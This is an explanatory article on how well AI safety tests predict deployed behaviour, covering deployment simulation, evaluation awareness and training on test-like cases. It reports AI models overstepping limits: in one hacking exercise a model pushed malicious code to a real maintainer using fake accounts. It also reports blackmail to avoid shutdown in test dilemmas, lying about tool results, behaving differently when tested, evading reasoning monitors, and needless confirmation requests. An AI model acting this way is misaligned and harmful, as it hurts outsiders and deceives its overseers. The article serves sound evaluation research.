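METR's maintainer study provides some evidence that a benchmark can show which model is better even when its scores are too high. METR estimated how long a task each model could handle, both by the automatic tests and by the maintainers' standard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on both measures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came last by the tests and tied for last with GPT-5 by the maintainers' standard, so a team choosing between the two Claude models could have relied on the benchmark. The benchmark was a worse guide to GPT-5, which came second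 by the tests.

The scores also matched the general direction of progress. Between early 2025 and early 2026, models improved greatly on coding benchmarks, and the best available evidence on experienced developers went from showing that AI slowed them down to suggesting that it probably saved them time. Anyone who dismissed the benchmarks because of the 2025 trial would have been slow to expect this change. But nobody could have worked out the size of the saving from the scores, and METR's trials can no longer measure it well.

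## Safety tests compared with how released models behave

A safety test measures how often a model does something it should not, such as helping with a crime or lying about its work. Evaluators usually pick prompts likely to provoke a failure, so models fail far more often in the test than in ordinary use. But a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would elsewhere, and so look safer than it is.

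The first effect can be very large. OpenAI tests its models on "Challenging Prompts", which come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, gave unsafe answers to 16.9% of the prompts about graphic violence. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) found such violence in 13.7 of every 100,000 replies in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The test rate was more than 1,200 times as high.

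Developers use scores such as the 16.9% to compare models, not to forecast how often a model will fail in use. They assume that a model that fails more often on hard prompts will also fail more often in use, but this is not always true. GPT-5.2 produced disallowed sexual content for 3.9% of the hard prompts, down from 6.6% for GPT-5.1, yet in real conversations the rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

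### Replaying real conversations with a new model

In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which uses ordinary conversations as the test:

1. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, strip out identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. The new model writes the next reply in place of the old one.
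3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. A language model with fixed instructions checks each reply for the known kinds. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader checks the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Williams and colleagues tried this on OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, 11 of which involved harmful content, such as hate or encouraging delusions. Most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

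For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before they saw the outcomes. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. For earlier models, the researchers worked out afterwards what the method would have forecast.

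### How accurate the forecasts were

Before a release, a developer mainly wants to know which problems will get worse. Hard prompts existed for nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of one of these nine changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 cases (92%), and the hard prompts did so in seven (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the test, so it could not show any change. The simulation's only miss was the rise in sexual content with GPT-5.2, which the hard prompts also missed.

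The simulation's advantage was smaller when the researchers included minor changes. In that comparison, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases, compared with 16 for the hard prompts.

Simulating deployment gives a direct estimate of how often a behaviour will occur after release, which the hard prompts do not. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were much more accurate than that, and some were much less accurate.

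| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tool results would triple, even though OpenAI had no hard prompts for that behaviour. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while appearing to run a search. The true rate was 21 times the forecast.

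Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat a very simple baseline, which assumes that every rate stays the same as for the previous model. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The published scores imply that it would still have been slightly worse even with calculator hacking excluded, because of its large error on fabricated facts.

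The simulation beat the no-change assumption on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only three of the other nine. This comparison somewhat favours the simulation, because the no-change assumption is bound to do badly on behaviours that changed a lot, and a developer cannot know beforehand which those will be. But only the simulation can warn of a new problem, so a large forecast change is a good reason to investigate before release, even if the exact figure is unreliable.

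To compare the hard prompts with the simulation, the researchers converted scores on the prompts into expected rates, using the relationship between scores and rates in earlier models. The simulation was closer for six of nine behaviours. The researchers corrected a mistake in this comparison after seeing the outcomes, which made the hard prompts look better, and they no longer count the result as confirming their prediction.

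Forecast and actual rates were also strongly correlated, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others whichever model is in use. Even last year's rates would therefore correlate well with this year's. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts and the previous model's rates both had a correlation of just under 0.9 with the actual rates.

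The researchers knew of only one significant new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT during this period, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. Their audit for unlisted misbehaviour found it when they ran the audit retrospectively. However, calculator hacking was fairly common in that model, so the result is weak evidence that the audit would find something rarer.

### Where the errors came from

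A forecast can fail because people start having different conversations, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the model is used. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. Any difference between those simulated replies and the real ones came from the simulation. The difference between its replies to the old and new conversations showed the effect of the change in the mix of conversations.

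Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the simulation was inaccurate mainly because they generated replies with different software from the one that runs ChatGPT, and they have since fixed this.

That is encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulation, but they cannot sample next month's conversations. However, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products. A model with a major new tool could attract very different requests, and reweighting old conversations would not help with requests nobody had made before. The mix of requests also shifts without a new model. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during that time. Using only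 the latest conversations might therefore improve the forecasts.

Comparing forecasts with outcomes cannot reveal every error, because the same grader produces both numbers. If the grader misses a certain kind of lie before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though both figures are too low. False alarms can also inflate the figures substantially when the behaviour is this rare. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would add ten cases per 100,000, more than the measured rate of unsafe advice about self-harm (3.7 per 100,000).

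### Coding agents and public conversations

Replaying a chat is fairly simple, but a coding agent may run hundreds of commands whose results depend on files and websites that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the result of each command. The second model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time and a database of earlier results.

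Researchers tested the simulation's realism on about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI's own staff by asking a model to tell real continuations from simulated ones. The simulated version passed as real 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, about what guessing would give. Simulated and real rates of misbehaviour were also similar when GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions. This checks the simulation but does not show how well it forecasts a new model's behaviour. OpenAI has continued to use the method, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section of such forecasts.

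Outside researchers cannot replay private ChatGPT conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried substituting 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. This raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An independent evaluator could use WildChat to spot large differences between models, but could not put much trust in small ones.

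### Signs that a model recognises a test

Replaying real conversations also makes a test harder to recognise. Many safety tests contain clues, such as exam-style wording, from which a model can work out that it is being tested, much as a dog can work out where a target is from an evaluator's movements. To look for evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a safety test and for "metagaming", which means any reasoning about how somebody might monitor or grade the model.

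| | Real use | Simulation | Tests for scheming | Tests for cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classifies it as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions a safety test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Reasoning includes metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

The tests for scheming look for deception or sabotage by a model, and the tests for cheating look for ways it might earn a good grade without doing the work.

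The top row shows how recognisable a test is to a model asked to look for signs of one, but not whether the model noticed while working. The second row comes closer to showing that, though a model may recognise a test without writing it down. The rate also varied widely between tests. The 26.8% comes mostly from one sabotage test, where the rate was 43.7%, while in eight of the 15 scheming tests it was zero.

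A model's remark that it may be in a test doesn't prove that it is in one. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one commenter explains that models also make these remarks in real use, for instance when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly.

Evaluation awareness seems to be growing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. If the newer model recognises more of these tests, it could score the same as the older one but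 behave worse when it does not suspect a test.

### A hacking exercise that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the conditions as deliberately permissive, with internet access on and some safety filters off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

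The model had described the people it was targeting as "personas", so perhaps it attacked only because it thought they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They took the model's own summary of its work from just before the attack, removed the misleading words, and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The model continued from the edited summary, while another language model simulated the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet.

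Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 clarifications. Yet with about four clarifications, it said more often than not that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person when the researchers stopped and asked it. With an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 runs.

A set of questions about right and wrong would have been a very favourable test for this model, because it could answer correctly and then do the opposite in the middle of a long task. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would cause harm. For some of them, the gap between answers and actions almost disappeared when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, so its size depends on the question's wording.

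The researchers then built 100 other simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while three newer Claude models did so in 1% or fewer. This could be a large improvement, but the newer models also suspected much more often that the exercise was a test of their conduct, a possibility Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say how much of the drop is due to better behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the cause.

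A test can also overstate the danger, because a model that treats the outsiders as simulated may attack when it would have left real people alone. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, and in 89% it stated that the results of its commands were fabricated. They were, but the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, and models sometimes make the same claim when it is false. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often remarks about being in a simulation appear in real internal use. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real.

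Another test ranked two of OpenAI's models in the opposite order. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a company test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. In AISI's exercises, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked an outsider in 7% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The two tests use different tasks and define failure differently, so both results can be correct. A company that had seen only one result could easily choose the wrong model for its own work.

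### Training a model on cases like the test

Developers also use safety tests to decide what to fix, which can make the tests less informative. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI system can reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of attempts across three such tests.

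The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI system resisted temptation. This reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. Training on examples in which the system also explained its values reduced it to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of this material reduced it to about 1%. But the training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered other situations.

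The researchers had more success with training material that looked quite different from the test. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI system gives careful advice, whereas in the test the model itself had to act. This training matched the best result on the test dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in the audits. This success depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

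In another experiment, documents about those principles and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although neither resembled the test.

Anthropic had already seen this problem in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. After Anthropic trained the model on dilemmas like those in the test, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike the training examples, it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

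As with contamination, a good score after such training may show only that the model has learned to answer this kind of question. Kutasov and colleagues consider the training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much. The score of the model trained on advice is better evidence because its training contained nothing like the test. However, the audits are still tests, and the experiments did not measure how either model would behave with real users.

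Training directly on a failure is sometimes sensible. If users have found a phrase that makes a model ignore its rules, a developer can train the model to resist that phrase. But the improved test score is not evidence of how the model will respond to other phrases.

### Rare, severe and unfamiliar situations

Replaying ordinary use measures common problems well, but it can easily miss rare ones. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. Suppose a model makes a catastrophic mistake once in ten million conversations. A sample of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one example. If a service handled 100 million conversations a day, the mistake would happen about ten times a day.

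If a million replayed conversations contain no failures of some kind, the true rate could still be as high as three in a million, at 95% confidence. A rate that low would be reassuring if the failure were a rude reply, but not if it were help with a biological weapon.

Deliberately hard tests can find such failures because they create the dangerous situation again and again. The rate of failure in use is the product of two numbers:

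rate in use = how often the situation arises × how often the model fails in it

Suppose a situation arises once in a million conversations and a model fails in it 60% of the time. A replay of a million conversations would most likely contain no failures, while a test with 100 versions of the situation would produce about 60. The test measures the failure rate within that situation well, but 60% is a poor forecast of the overall rate, which is 0.6 in a million. To calculate the overall rate from the test result, an evaluator has to estimate how often the situation arises.

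That estimate can be very difficult to make. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), for example, describes a scan of about 481 million records of work by Anthropic's models, mostly from testing and training. The scan found four incidents in which a model had broken into real outside systems, and no others as serious. Most of the records gave the model no chance to do such a thing, so a rate of four in 481 million makes break-ins look rarer than they are when a model has the chance. Anthropic had found three of the four in an earlier search of about 141,000 records of hacking exercises in which it thought the model might have had internet access, a rate of one in 47,000.

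All four happened because somebody told the model it had no internet access, then connected the exercise to the internet by mistake. A sample of ordinary conversations would be very unlikely to include that situation, and it would not include the requests people will make once a new model can do something its predecessor could not. OpenAI's simulation also replaces only one reply at a time, while the attack in AISI's exercise developed over a long task. In preliminary experiments, simulating several replies did not improve the forecasts much, but those forecasts were for common misbehaviour in chats.

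Malicious users are another reason to keep the hard tests. They try one wording after another until something works, then reuse it or share it. A model that almost never gives dangerous help in normal use may therefore give it readily to the few people who want it most, and only a test that imitates their persistence will measure how readily.

Researchers can partly combine the two approaches by replaying real conversations but choosing many more of the risky ones, then reweighting the results to match ordinary use. Williams and colleagues suggest this as a future improvement. It would let researchers measure rare failures with fewer conversations, provided that the records already contain risky situations they can recognise.
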